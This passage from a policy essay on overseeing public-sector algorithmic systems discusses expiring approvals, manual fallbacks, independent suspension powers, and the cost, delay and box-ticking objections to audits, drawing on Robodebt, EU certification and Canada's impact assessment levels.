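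When an approval has an expiry date, someone has to make the case for keeping the system, which would otherwise continue even if everyone was too busy to review it. With a two-year approval, a committee at Michigan would have had to decide whether the first sepsis model's alerts were still worth having after the poor test results, and record its reasons.

The EU has a limited version of this idea. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type. Most providers of hiring, credit and similar systems will not need a certificate, because they assess themselves.

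An approval that expires is dangerous without a fallback. If a benefits agency no longer has enough staff to process claims by hand, shutting down its software on a fixed date would leave people without money, so officials would renew the approval whatever the review found. The agency therefore has to practise working without the software, perhaps by processing a few hundred claims by hand every quarter. This would also give it an independent set of results to compare with the software's.

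The power to suspend a system has to belong to someone who will not suffer for using it. The official in charge of the system is often the one who promised it would save money. She should be able to suspend it, but so should someone outside her part of the organisation, such as an ombudsman or an independent committee. The outside reviewers who objected to Robodebt did not have the power to suspend it.

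### Cost, delay and box-ticking

The burden of checking depends heavily on the size of the programme. If each check takes 20 minutes, 600 checks take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. That is a modest amount of work for an agency that makes half a million decisions a year. An agency that makes 2,000 would have to check nearly a third of them. It could sensibly rely more on complaints and on checking the groups most likely to have problems. Canada's levels are a reasonable attempt to match the effort to the danger, if departments score their systems honestly.

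Delay can also hurt people, because a three-month review may postpone a correction to a faulty program or keep applicants waiting for a service that the program would have made faster. The FDA's advance approvals suit improvements that a company can plan and test. An organisation could release an urgent repair at once and review it within days. It should be slower to extend a system to new people or purposes, because these changes are rarely urgent and are the most likely to raise ethical questions.

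Box-ticking is the most serious of the three objections. A department could treat Canada's questionnaire as Knight Capital's staff treated their reviews, by confirming the items on a list, and adding more questions would not prevent this. Publishing the answers helps if outsiders have the time and knowledge to challenge them. The Treasury Board Secretariat could provide a stronger safeguard by picking a few systems at random each year, including some on Level I and some that departments had classed as exempt, and having independent experts repeat the assessments from the original evidence. If the experts placed six of 20 systems on a higher level than the departments had, the government would know that it could not trust the departments' scores.
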